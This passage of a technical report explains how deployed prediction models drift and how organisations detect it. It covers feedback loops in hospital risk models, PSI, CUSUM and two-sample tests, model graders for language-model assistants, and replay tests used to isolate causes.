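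The hospital with a fixed alert threshold of 30% has no stable model, because any prediction above the threshold leads to a recorded risk of 20% and any prediction below it leads to 40%. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a cut-off at one half. In practice, doctors also use their own judgement, which makes the jump in recorded risk at the threshold less abrupt.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Performative Prediction* lets the data depend on a model's parameters, while *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets them depend on its predictions, which makes sense because staff see only the predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes retraining with a penalty that prevents large jumps. In the example with *ε* = 1, moving halfway from 40% towards 0% would give 20%, which is stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms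 in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of methods that update a model continually, provided that their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

All this assumes that *D* stays the same, so that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. When operators check less closely or write different notes as they gain experience, that assumption fails, and the stable model changes as their habits change.

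### Why a stable model need not be the best

A stable model fits the data that arise under it, but a different model might have led to better data. For the hospital with *ε* = 0.5, the options look like this:

| Predicted risk | Patients out of 100 who deteriorate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7% (stable) | 26.7 | 0.196 |
| 32.5% (lowest error) | 23.8 | 0.189 |
| 40% (risk without treatment) | 20.0 | 0.200 |

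The stable model is perfectly calibrated, yet more patients deteriorate under it than under either alternative. The model with the lowest error overstates the risk, which leads to more treatment and makes bad outcomes rarer and therefore easier to predict. The original model has the highest error of the three but the best results for patients, so a hospital that judges models only by their accuracy would not choose it.

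Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable and lowest-error models are close together when the data react weakly and the loss function is sharply curved. The models are at most *2Lε/γ* apart, where *L* measures how much the loss can change when a case changes. Without those conditions, the gap can be serious. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk, even though *ε* < *γ/β* holds. Convergence alone is therefore not evidence that a model is good.

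### Retraining in simulated intensive care

In a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Vaid and colleagues estimated how much damage retraining could do with realistic data. They used about 130,000 intensive care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The researchers simulated the models' effect on care, since no hospital had used them on these patients. They changed a share of the correctly predicted bad outcomes in the historical data to good ones, as if staff had acted on the warning and succeeded, and called this share the effective intervention rate.

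For the retraining scenario, they divided the Boston data into ten periods. They trained a model to predict death on one period, applied it to the next, edited the outcomes and retrained. After each round they set the alert threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths. With an effective intervention rate of 5%, one retraining lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Of every 1,000 patients who survived, the model would have flagged 730 instead of 560. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as in the worked example.

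The loss is surprisingly large for so few edited outcomes. Part of it may come from neglect, which the simulation represented by also changing the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive. These patients had low scores, and catching 90% of all deaths when a few have low scores can require a much lower threshold. The comparison model represents laboratory conditions, where predictions don't affect care, so the gap probably reflects neglect as well as successful treatment. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no effect on care, 0.48 when the rate of successful treatment was 5% and 0.41 when it was 50%. The tenfold increase in successful treatment therefore lowered specificity less than the step from no effect to 5% did.

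### Several models in one hospital

Acting on one model's predictions can also make the data worse for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. They then trained a new model on the records from that period to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in its training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. At an effective intervention rate of 5%, acting on the first model's predictions prevented 18 of those 404 deaths, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. At a rate of 50%, it prevented 185, and specificity fell to 0.54. AUROC changed little, from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst.

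In another scenario, both models ran at the same time. If a doctor acts on the kidney warning, the patient's condition changes, and the death prediction made from earlier measurements may no longer apply. The models made 23,053 predictions of each kind. When staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 kidney predictions and 141 death predictions became invalid. When they acted on 75%, 5,841 and 6,962 became invalid, about fifty times as many.

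The researchers' measure of accuracy, which counts every invalid prediction as a failure, fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death. This probably overstates the harm, since an outdated prediction can still be correct. The scenario also included a dummy model and let staff act on false alarms. Making new predictions after each treatment change would avoid much of the problem, but the hospital would have to collect new measurements each time.

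ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining and 8% to 15% when another model had already been in use. Models used together lost 1% to 28% of their accuracy. An accompanying editorial compared this with language models that deteriorate when developers train them on their own output, a process closer to the loop in which errors are copied.

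### Simulations of copied errors

In a 2020 study, Adam and colleagues simulated that second loop with records of 31,269 intensive care patients from the Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death, the simulation changed the record to a death and used it for the next update. One model's false positive rate started at 20% and rose with each update, while its AUROC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to restore the 20% rate, but they had to use records that already contained false deaths.

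They also compared models updated every year with one that never changed after 1997. Updating was clearly better when the records were clean, but the unchanged model did better when they contained copied errors. Training only on the previous year's data was among the worst methods in the simulation, although earlier research had recommended it after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. So the method that adapts fastest to a new record system also learns copied errors fastest. Including the original training data slowed the decline.

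In the 2022 study, the threshold with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 19%, but a stricter threshold with a rate of 9% led to better AUROC in later years. Larger neural networks deteriorated more than simple ones when the initial error rate was high, because they can fit the false labels more closely. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem when the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, and staff copy every error, nearly half of the recorded cases will be false.

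In the simulations, human checking helped more than the number of errors it removed would suggest. A model with a 20% false positive rate and half of its errors corrected at random deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate and no corrections. Both passed on about the same number of errors at first, but random correction also removed some of the first model's most confident mistakes. Most of the simulations assumed that staff copied every error, so those show a worst case.

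### Evidence from a working hospital

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied whether it was safe to retrain CHARTwatch, which has predicted patient deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome. Of the scenarios they simulated, the one that best fitted their observations was that alerts prevented the outcome in 10% of patients who would otherwise have had it.

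In the worked example, a rate of 10% would reduce recorded events from 40 to 36, a change a hospital could easily miss. When Colacci and colleagues simulated retraining, each round changed AUROC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over several rounds. Vaid and colleagues found a drop of 9.5% after one round at half that intervention rate. The two studies used different patients and models, and the Toronto result suggests that the larger drop does not apply generally.

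The Toronto study used real alerts but simulated the retraining, and nobody could observe what would have happened to the same patients without an alert. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the 100 alerts, so in some cases they might have acted anyway. The result is a good reason to estimate the size of the feedback loop before retraining, but it does not show that the loop is always small.

### Recording what staff did

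Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record whether staff acted on each prediction. Developers can then add treatment as an input or leave out treated patients when they retrain a model. Neither method fully restored performance in the simulations. Models given the added input relied too heavily on it and did worse on new patients. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also calls on government agencies to issue guidelines.

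Leaving patients out of the data can create a new bias. If the hospital in the example removes all 100 treated patients, the new data contain hardly anyone at high risk. Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule that removes only patients who had an alert and no bad outcome, and found that it may help. But in the example, this rule removes 80 patients and keeps the 20 who deteriorated, so deterioration looks certain for such patients. The rule may preserve the ranking of patients by risk, but developers would have to recalibrate the model.

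A log also can't show whether an alert caused the treatment that followed it. Keeping the log takes staff time, and staff can change their behaviour if managers use it to judge them. When Penda Health tracked unresolved alerts, its clinicians had a reason to make the alerts disappear. Vaid and colleagues add that hospitals without such a log would have to stop using their models until they had one, and patients would lose any benefit in the meantime.

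### Estimating the risk without treatment

A developer can instead predict what would happen if nobody treated the patient:

*P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)*

*Y₀* is the outcome without treatment. In the example, the answer is 40% no matter how many patients the hospital treats, so successful treatment would no longer make the model look wrong.

The hospital never sees *Y₀* for treated patients, so it has to infer it from untreated patients with the same recorded inputs. This works only if the two groups would have had the same risk without treatment. Suppose doctors leave 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated because they look well, and 2 of them deteriorate. The estimate is 10%, far below the true 40%, because the doctors used information that was not in the record. If doctors treat everyone with a certain set of inputs, the hospital has no untreated patients to compare them with.

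Feng's *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* shows that valid assessment is still possible if treatment depends only on recorded inputs, or if the bias in who gets treated stays constant. The second condition allows control charts that adjust for treatment, but that condition fails if doctors come to trust the model more. Adam and colleagues consider it impractical to use methods that require a model of treatment.

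There is also an ethical objection. If some patients go untreated because they have poor access to care, much of the evidence about untreated risk comes from their bad outcomes. The hospital would then treat other patients based on an estimate it can't check directly.

### Withholding the prediction at random

A hospital can check its model directly by choosing some patients at random and storing their predictions without showing them to staff. Because the group is random, its outcomes are a fair test of the model, and comparing them with other patients' outcomes shows whether the predictions help. Fosset and colleagues note that tracking outcomes without a comparison group cannot show whether the tool caused them.

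Suppose the hospital withholds the alert for 100 of 1,000 flagged patients like those in the example. If these patients go untreated, about 40 deteriorate, giving an estimate of 40% with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 50%. But 20 of those 40 would not have deteriorated if staff had seen the alert. Halving the width of the interval requires withholding the alert for 400 patients, which results in 80 preventable deteriorations.

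Randomly withholding alerts is hard to justify once a hospital knows that they work. It is easier to justify while their benefit is uncertain, because alerts can also lead to needless treatment and distract staff from other patients. Adam and colleagues argue that randomising decisions may also make clinicians lose trust in the system, because it treats similar patients differently.

Staff who don't see an alert may still recognise a sick patient, so the risk in the comparison group is the risk under usual care. If staff save 10 of the 40 unaided, the recorded risk is 30%. Doctors who have learned from earlier alerts may also apply those lessons to patients in the comparison group, which makes the tool look less useful than it is.

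Chen, Sjoding and Wiens point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that evaluating a model only on the comparison group wastes the data from everyone else. Their method uses both groups, so a hospital might need to withhold fewer predictions to get an equally precise estimate. The hospital could also randomise only patients close to the alert threshold, who probably have less to gain from an alert, but it would learn nothing about those at highest risk. If it randomises only during the initial trial, no later patient loses a useful warning, but the estimate becomes outdated as patients and treatments change.

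## How drift is detected

An organisation that measures a model's accuracy only once won't know when that accuracy changes. To detect changes, it has to monitor the model, which means continuing to collect data from the running system and comparing the data with what it expects. Outcome labels, which record what actually happened, allow the most direct comparison but can take days or years to arrive, so organisations also watch less informative signals that arrive sooner.

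### Signals in order of arrival

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry, such as missing inputs, delays, overrides and approvals | Seconds to hours | Broken data feeds, slower work processes, changes in how staff respond | Whether the outputs are right |
| Input distribution | Once enough cases have come in to compare | A new mix of cases, a field with a new meaning | Whether the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes |
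| Output distribution | Once the model has handled those cases | More or fewer flags, longer answers, more refusals | Whether the new outputs are better or worse |
| Human review | Hours to weeks | Wrong outputs, and often the reason for them | Mistakes that don't show in the record |
| Outcome labels | Days to years | Calibration and discrimination | Outcomes that treatment prevented or nobody checked |

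At the hospital whose laboratory moved, lactate results reached the sepsis model too late. Telemetry would show the rise in missing values on the first day. The input distribution would soon show an unusual number of patients with a lactate of exactly 1.5, the typical value that the software substitutes for a missing result. After perhaps a week, the hospital would have enough cases to see that the model was raising fewer alerts. A doctor who read a sample of records might then find patients with obvious signs of sepsis and no alert. The diagnoses that confirm the missed cases would arrive 3 to 14 days after each prediction.

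This order fits Kopanitsa's finding that missing and late inputs tended to change before performance did. But early signals can mislead. A template with "no" already ticked makes the telemetry look better while the data gets worse. Under pure concept drift, the inputs and outputs keep the same distribution, so the hospital has to wait for reviewers or outcome labels to detect it.

Telemetry is the main source of evidence about operators, because the model's inputs and outputs may look the same even if staff stop reading alerts before they dismiss them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) advises tracking whether clinicians engage with a tool, act on its recommendations or find ways around it. However, the override rate can rise because the model has got worse or because staff have become better at spotting its mistakes. It can fall because the model has improved or because staff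 have stopped checking.

When labels are missing, teams often treat a change in inputs or outputs as a sign that accuracy has fallen, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025). This sign is unreliable: *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) cites practitioners' reports that some shifts do no harm and some failures cause no detectable shift.

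### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of how far a distribution has moved. An analyst divides the cases into groups and compares each group's share in a baseline period, *pᵢ*, with its share now, *qᵢ*:

*PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)*

The index is 0 if no share has changed. For the earlier example, in which the mix of routine and complex cases moved from 90/10 to 70/30, it is

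*(0.7 − 0.9) · ln(0.7 / 0.9) + (0.3 − 0.1) · ln(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27*

For a numerical input such as age, the analyst has to choose the groups, often ten with equal shares in the baseline period.

A convention from credit scoring treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate shift and anything above 0.25 as a large one. The example would therefore set off an alarm, but the thresholds are not based on how much harm a shift does. If the model is right about 95% of routine cases and 95% of complex ones, its accuracy is still 95% after the change.

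The population stability index (PSI) can also be small when there is a serious problem. Suppose complex cases rise from 1% to 3% of the total, and the model gets half of them wrong. It now makes three times as many mistakes on complex cases, yet the PSI is only 0.02.

The convention also applies the same limits regardless of the number of cases. With ten groups and a large baseline, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of new cases. A clinic that compares 100 patients at a time will average about 0.09 when nothing has changed, close to the limit for "stable". A hospital that compares 10,000 will average about 0.001, so it could detect much smaller shifts than the convention suggests.

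### Two-sample tests at high volume

A two-sample test accounts for the number of cases. It gives the probability, called the p-value, of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. Monitoring software typically raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5%.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is often used for numerical inputs. If 40% of last year's patients and 47% of this month's are under 50, the gap at age 50 is 7 percentage points. The test finds the age at which this gap is largest. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the largest gap must reach about 6 points to trigger an alarm at the 5% level, but with a million in each, 0.2 points is enough.

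At high volume, the test therefore picks up differences that are real but too small to matter. Suppose the share of complex cases rises from 10% to 10.5%. With 1,000 cases in each period, the p-value for a test of the two shares is about 0.7. With 100,000, it is 0.0002. At either volume, the model in the earlier example would flag less than 8.7% of all cases instead of 8.5%, and the PSI would be 0.0003.

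Chance also causes false alarms. If software tests 50 inputs every day at the 5% significance level, it will raise 2.5 a day on average when nothing has changed. A 0.1% level would cut this to one every 20 days, but it would not prevent alarms about trivial differences, because their p-values keep shrinking as more data comes in. To avoid those alarms, an organisation has to decide how large a shift would matter and ignore anything smaller.

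Deciding whether a change counts as drift requires knowledge of the work. Leest and colleagues report that two-sample tests raise too many alarms when nobody has specified what normal variation looks like. Engineers often write their own rules instead, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. Many of these rules are recorded only in chat messages or personal notes, so other teams can't reuse them. The baseline also matters, since a hospital that compares January with July will find a shift every winter.

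### Adding up small changes

The methods above compare two periods, so they can miss a change that builds up slowly. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations over time. For a measure that should not rise, the rule is

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − (μ + k))*

Here *xₜ* is the latest reading and *μ* is the baseline. The allowance *k* is the amount by which a reading can exceed the baseline without adding to the sum. The sum *S* starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

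Suppose staff normally override 10% of a model's alerts. The hospital sets an allowance of 1 percentage point and an alarm limit of 5 points, so only the part of each reading above 11% counts:

| Week | Override rate | Amount above 11% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 12% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 13% | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 13% | 2 | 6 |

The alarm sounds in week five, although no single week looks extreme. If staff receive 400 alerts a week, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from chance alone. A chart that used only one week's data at a time, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would raise an alarm only above 14.5%.

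The sum can't go below 0, so a run of unusually good weeks does not delay the alarm when things get worse. To detect a fall, the hospital needs a second sum that adds up how far readings fall below 9%. A falling override rate may deserve just as much attention as a rising one, because it can mean staff have started to accept alerts without reading them.

### Delay and false alarms

A lower limit detects changes sooner but also raises more false alarms. These are approximate averages for the same chart, with the same weekly variation:

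| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a lasting rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 points | 16 months | 4 weeks |
| 5 points | 8.5 years | 6 weeks |

For one chart, a limit of 5 points seems worth the three extra weeks of delay because it nearly eliminates false alarms. But a hospital that watches 50 unrelated measures with that limit would still get a false alarm about every nine weeks. With a limit of 2 points, it would get about two a week, and its engineers could develop alert fatigue.

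The allowance involves a similar trade-off. A lasting rise to only 11% would take about 20 weeks to set off the alarm at the 5-point limit, because an average reading at that level adds nothing to the sum. With a smaller allowance, the alarm would detect the rise sooner, but chance variation would add to the sum more often.

The right balance depends on how much harm accumulates before anyone responds. An extra three weeks of delay may be acceptable for a model that sorts appointment requests but not for one that decides which patients get urgent treatment.

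### When treatment changes the outcomes

All these charts can mislead when staff act on the predictions, because accuracy may appear to fall only because treatment prevented the predicted outcome. The hospital could monitor only untreated patients, but most of them have low predicted risks, and the group changes as clinicians come to trust the model more or less.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, developed a chart for this situation that tracks how often untreated patients with a given predicted risk have the bad outcome. If clinicians start to treat more of the patients with a 40% risk, fewer untreated patients remain at that risk level, but their rate of bad outcomes need not change. An overall measure such as AUROC would change, because the mix of predicted risks among untreated patients has changed.

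This approach works if treatment depends only on recorded facts, or if the bias in who gets treated stays constant. To illustrate the second condition, suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% would deteriorate at that rate if nobody treated them. Clinicians recognise and treat the sicker ones, so only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If this figure later rises to 28% and the bias is still 10 points, the true risk has risen to 38%. The hospital doesn't know the size of the bias, so it can't calculate the 38%, but it can detect the rise of 8 points. If clinicians also get better at picking out the sicker patients and the bias grows to 15 points, the observed rate will be only 23%, hiding most of the rise.

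The chart is a form of CUSUM. For each untreated patient, it compares the outcome with the risk expected from the prediction, then adds up the differences. The method sets the alarm limit by simulating many sequences of outcomes in which nothing has changed and finding a level that only a small share of them would cross. It can also estimate the model's initial performance from early patients, since a hospital rarely knows it exactly.

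### How the chart performed

Feng and colleagues tested the chart in simulations with a target of one false alarm in ten monitoring periods. The chart raised more false alarms than that when the initial sample of patients was small, but came close to the target as the sample grew.

Clinicians' trust in a model's predictions could delay the detection of drift. In one simulation, the risk increased most among high-risk patients, and clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. This left the monitoring chart with very little information about the patients whose risk had changed most, so the alarm came much later than when treatment was unrelated to the prediction. When the risk changed for low-risk patients as well, trust made little difference. In another simulation, clinicians' use of unrecorded information changed at the same time as the patients' risk, and the chance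 of detecting the change fell by 30%.

The researchers also applied the chart to historical data on 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, froze it, and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart's sum started to rise in May 2020, and the chart raised an alarm late that year. During the pandemic, the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different patients were having surgery, and many people had been exposed to the virus, but the chart couldn't show which of these changes mattered.

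The result is encouraging but not strong evidence. The researchers set the probability of a false alarm at 20%, they assumed that treatment depended only on the prediction, and no hospital was using the model to make decisions. If the change did begin in May, the chart took about half a year to detect it.

### What to monitor

A hospital also has to decide which kind of failure should trigger an alarm. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared three options for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. In the simulations, clinicians could respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment.

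| What the chart monitors | Assumptions with ordinary hospital data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The share of positive and negative predictions that are right | Recorded facts explain treatment, and every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment | A decline in one group can disappear in the average |
| The same shares within chosen groups of patients | The same | It needs more initial data and may miss a group nobody chose |
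| Whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group | Recorded facts explain treatment | An alarm is harder to interpret |

The charts in the top two rows correct for treatment by weighting patients. If patients of a certain type have a 25% chance of going without a follow-up appointment, each one who goes without counts four times. The hospital must first study how clinicians make these decisions, and the correction fails if some kinds of patient always get the same treatment. That is more likely when the model is accurate and clinicians follow it closely. The chart in the bottom row needs no weights, but the model must be well calibrated from the start, or the chart may raise an alarm about a fault the model already had.

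The simulations varied how much the risk rose, for which patients and under which treatment, in twelve combinations. Of the charts that took treatment into account, the one for extreme predictions consistently detected the change best. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues included a chart that ignored the effect of treatment. It detected drift fastest when risk rose for all patients, but this was partly because the model's positive predictions had already begun to look worse once clinicians acted on them. In some other scenarios, it was among the slowest.

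They also simulated a hospital that assigned follow-up appointments partly at random. This sped up detection only when the risk had changed under the treatment that clinicians rarely chose. It made little difference for the extreme-prediction chart. A hospital may therefore be able to avoid randomising treatment if its records explain clinicians' decisions, but it can't verify that from the same data.

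### Fixed test prompts

Many uses of language models never produce an outcome label. For example, no later event shows whether a summary was good. One alternative is to run a fixed set of test prompts every day or week and compare the results. Because the inputs stay the same, a lasting change in the results must come from the model, the software around it or the grading.

Comparing results prompt by prompt helps detect drift. Suppose an assistant passes 180 out of 200 tests one month and 170 the next. If the two months used unrelated sets of prompts, the drop from 90% to 85% could easily be chance (p = 0.13). But if the prompts were the same, the organisation might see that 14 went from pass to fail and only 4 from fail to pass. That imbalance is less likely to be chance (p = 0.03).

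The prompts have to go through the same software that operators use. A test that sent prompts directly to the model through Anthropic's API would have missed the product changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026.

Even a perfect set of tests can't detect a change in what operators ask. Take a support assistant that answers 90% of billing questions and 60% of contract questions correctly. Its test set has the same mix as its users' questions at launch:

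| | Billing / contract questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, at launch and a year later | 80 / 20 | 84% |
| Users' questions at launch | 80 / 20 | 84% |
| Users' questions a year later | 40 / 60 | 72% |

The test score is still 84% after a year, but users get the right answer only 72% of the time. If operators have started using the assistant for something entirely new, the test set contains no questions of that kind. Updating the test prompts solves this problem but makes the new score hard to compare with the old one, so an organisation may want to keep the old set and add a separate one based on recent requests.

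### Human and model graders

People can assess how well an assistant handles current requests by grading a random sample of real conversations, much as reviewers can audit cases that a system did not escalate. Graders may become stricter or more lenient over time, which an organisation can check by mixing in answers they graded months earlier.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use a language model as the grader. The model receives the request, the answer and a set of criteria, and returns a score. This is most useful for agents, whose work can involve hundreds of steps. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a satisfactory final answer can hide unnecessary steps, failed tool calls or an unsafe action. A model grader can read the whole record of the agent's actions, which few people would have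 time to do.

But the grader also makes mistakes, and its mistakes can change. Let *p* be the true share of good answers, *a* the share of good answers that the grader passes and *b* the share of bad answers that it passes. The measured pass rate is

*a · p + b · (1 − p)*

Suppose the grader's supplier updates it, and it becomes more lenient towards bad answers:

| | Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Measured pass rate |
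|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Grader becomes lenient | 80% | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Assistant then gets worse | 75% | 95% | 40% | 81% |

The assistant has become worse, yet its measured pass rate is slightly higher than at the start.

A grader can drift even if its parameters never change. Its inputs are the assistant's answers, so a new mix of answers can change its error rate. If it passes 20% of bad billing answers and 60% of bad contract answers, it will pass a larger share of bad answers as users ask more about contracts. Operators may also learn to produce what the grader scores highly. Korom and colleagues raised this possibility when GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger improvement in Penda Health's notes than physicians' ratings did.

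The organisation can keep a fixed set of answers that people have graded and regularly run the grader on them. If the scores change, the grader has changed. Like fixed test prompts, this check can't show how the grader handles new kinds of answers, so people also need to grade a fresh sample from time to time.

### Studying usage without reading conversations

A fall in test scores is easier to interpret if the organisation knows what people use the system for. Reading their conversations with it is the most direct way to find out, but these may contain medical details, trade secrets or other private information.

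Software can instead reduce each conversation to a short description without names or other identifying details, group similar descriptions, and show analysts only the size and topic of each group. It can leave out small groups to protect individuals, but this makes new uses harder to spot. For example, if the software hides topics with fewer than 500 conversations a month, and 50 nurses each start asking about drug doses five times a month, analysts won't see those 250 conversations. The model that writes the descriptions can also drift in the same way as a grader.

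*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that would track totals, such as the volume of output and how often similar text appears in different settings, without needing the raw text or a way to follow individual users. In its example, several teams in an organisation use the same writing assistant. Each team finds the results helpful, but across the organisation the assistant keeps producing the same narrative structure for unrelated tasks, which testing individual prompts would not reveal.

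The proposal is a conceptual design, and people would have to interpret the signals. A sudden rise in output could mean that a team has automated a routine report or that someone is sending spam.

### Methods in practice

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues gives an idea of which methods organisations use. It covers 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from "gray literature", mostly the websites of monitoring tools. The most common detection methods are fixed thresholds, measures of the distance between distributions (such as the PSI), rule-based checks and model graders. Tools for traditional models rely more on comparing distributions, while those for generative models rely more on graders and detailed logs.

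Only two of the 94 sources cover concept drift monitoring. This may be partly because timely labels are lacking, a problem that 15 sources mention.

The sources also leave out parts of the deployed system. Naveed and colleagues divide it into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's multi-step work, the computing infrastructure, and the application in which people use the results. Most sources concentrate on the model, only eight cover four layers, and none covers all five.

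Software usually detects drift and sends alerts, while people still choose most of the measures and investigate the alerts. The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, is working out which part of the system caused a problem.

There is little published evidence that these methods work in practice. Of the 94 sources, 78 present a method or tool:

| Evidence that the method works | Sources |
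|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 24 |
| Test in a live system | 9 |

The review included only methods that practitioners had developed or used, so untried academic methods don't explain the low number of live tests. But 42 of the 45 sources without an evaluation are gray literature, and a company may have tested its product without publishing the results. Some vendors give usage figures instead of test results. One claims more than 4,000 teams as customers, which is evidence that the tool is popular but not that it detects drift.

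The published evaluations mostly measure whether a method detects a known problem and how fast it runs. They rarely measure whether staff solved problems sooner or whether users were better off.

The earlier review by Naveed and colleagues found that methods for monitoring accuracy and drift were more mature than those for fairness and other aspects of responsible use. In medicine, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues collected methods and the arguments for and against them in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024) but, according to the 2026 review, found little empirical evidence or practical guidance. Many hospitals may not be using any of these methods systematically. Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, reports that many radiology tools operate with limited monitoring, and radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI medical devices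 that the US regulator had authorised by December 2025.

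## How causes are separated and who must respond

An alarm rarely shows what caused it. For example, a hospital's frozen sepsis model might have flagged 8% of patients in the past but only 5% now. The supplier may have changed the software, laboratory results may be arriving late, or the hospital may be treating healthier patients. The hospital can test these explanations one at a time, starting with the easiest to check.

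### Checking the version

First, the hospital compares the current model version, threshold, settings and standing instructions with those from before the change. If they match, a deliberate update is not the cause.

This test depends on good records. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to keep their own record of the deployed version, even when the vendor supplies the updates. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends also recording the relevant inputs and outputs, and the clinician's interpretation if the output materially affected care, so that someone can later reconstruct the decision.

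A version log can't rule out an unannounced change by the supplier. Facchini found that an OpenAI model gave different results a year apart under the same dated name.

### Replaying old and new inputs

The hospital checks for a silent change by running last year's stored inputs through the current system and comparing the outputs with those stored at the time. If they match, the model and its software still process those inputs as before. For a language model, the hospital has to run each input several times because the answers vary by chance.

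The inputs the hospital stored determine what the replay tests. If it kept only the final numbers that entered the model, the replay tests the model alone. If it kept the raw patient records, the replay also tests the software that extracts values, converts units and fills in missing values. If replaying the final numbers reproduces the old outputs but replaying the raw records doesn't, the fault is in that software.

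The hospital then runs this month's inputs through the old configuration, an archived copy of the model, software and settings. If the old configuration also flags 5%, the current one is not the cause. This test catches faults that old inputs can't trigger, such as software that misreads a unit used only by a new laboratory machine.

| What changed | Last year's inputs, current system | This month's inputs, old configuration |
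|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | 8% flagged | 5% flagged |
| Only the model or software | 5% | 8% |
| Some of each | 6% | 7% |

If the inputs are responsible, a third replay can narrow the cause. The hospital fills in the laboratory results that arrived after the model had run on this month's cases, then runs the model on those cases again. If the flag rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, late results account for 2.5 of the 3 missing percentage points. The other half point could come from different patients or from changes in what staff enter.

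An organisation can't run a replay if the supplier has withdrawn the old version. Replays also don't show whether operators have started to check outputs less carefully, because the outputs are the same as before. If the alarm is about accuracy rather than the flag rate, the hospital also needs outcome labels, since replays can't detect concept drift.

### Comparing sites that changed at different times

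Suppose the hospital suspects that moving its laboratory caused the delays. Illness rates, staffing and many other things changed in the same months. If other hospitals use the same model, it can compare them. In this invented example, the figures are the share of sepsis patients flagged within an hour of arrival:

| | January–February | March–May | June–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, laboratory moved in March | 80% | 65% | 64% |
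| South, laboratory moved in June | 79% | 78% | 63% |
| East, laboratory never moved | 81% | 80% | 79% |

In March, detection fell by 15 points at North and by 1 point at the other two hospitals, so the move probably lowered detection by about 14 points. In June, it fell by 15 points at South and by 1 at East. Because the fall followed the move at each site, it can't be due to a season, an epidemic or a supplier update that reached all three hospitals at once.

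The estimate assumes that the hospitals would have followed the same trend without the moves. The assumption fails if North moved its laboratory because its results were already getting slower. It also fails if North introduced a new admission form in the same week, because the comparison can't separate two changes that always happen together. A hospital that has already moved its laboratory can also be a misleading comparison for hospitals that move later, if the effect of its own move is still growing.

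### Changing one rule at random

Random assignment is the strongest test of a routing or review rule. Suppose the hospital suspects that reviewers miss more errors when they see the model's answer before forming their own opinion. It randomly divides 2,000 escalated cases into two groups. Reviewers see the model's answer first in one group and record their own opinion first in the other. A later audit finds mistakes in 6% of the first group and 4% of the second.

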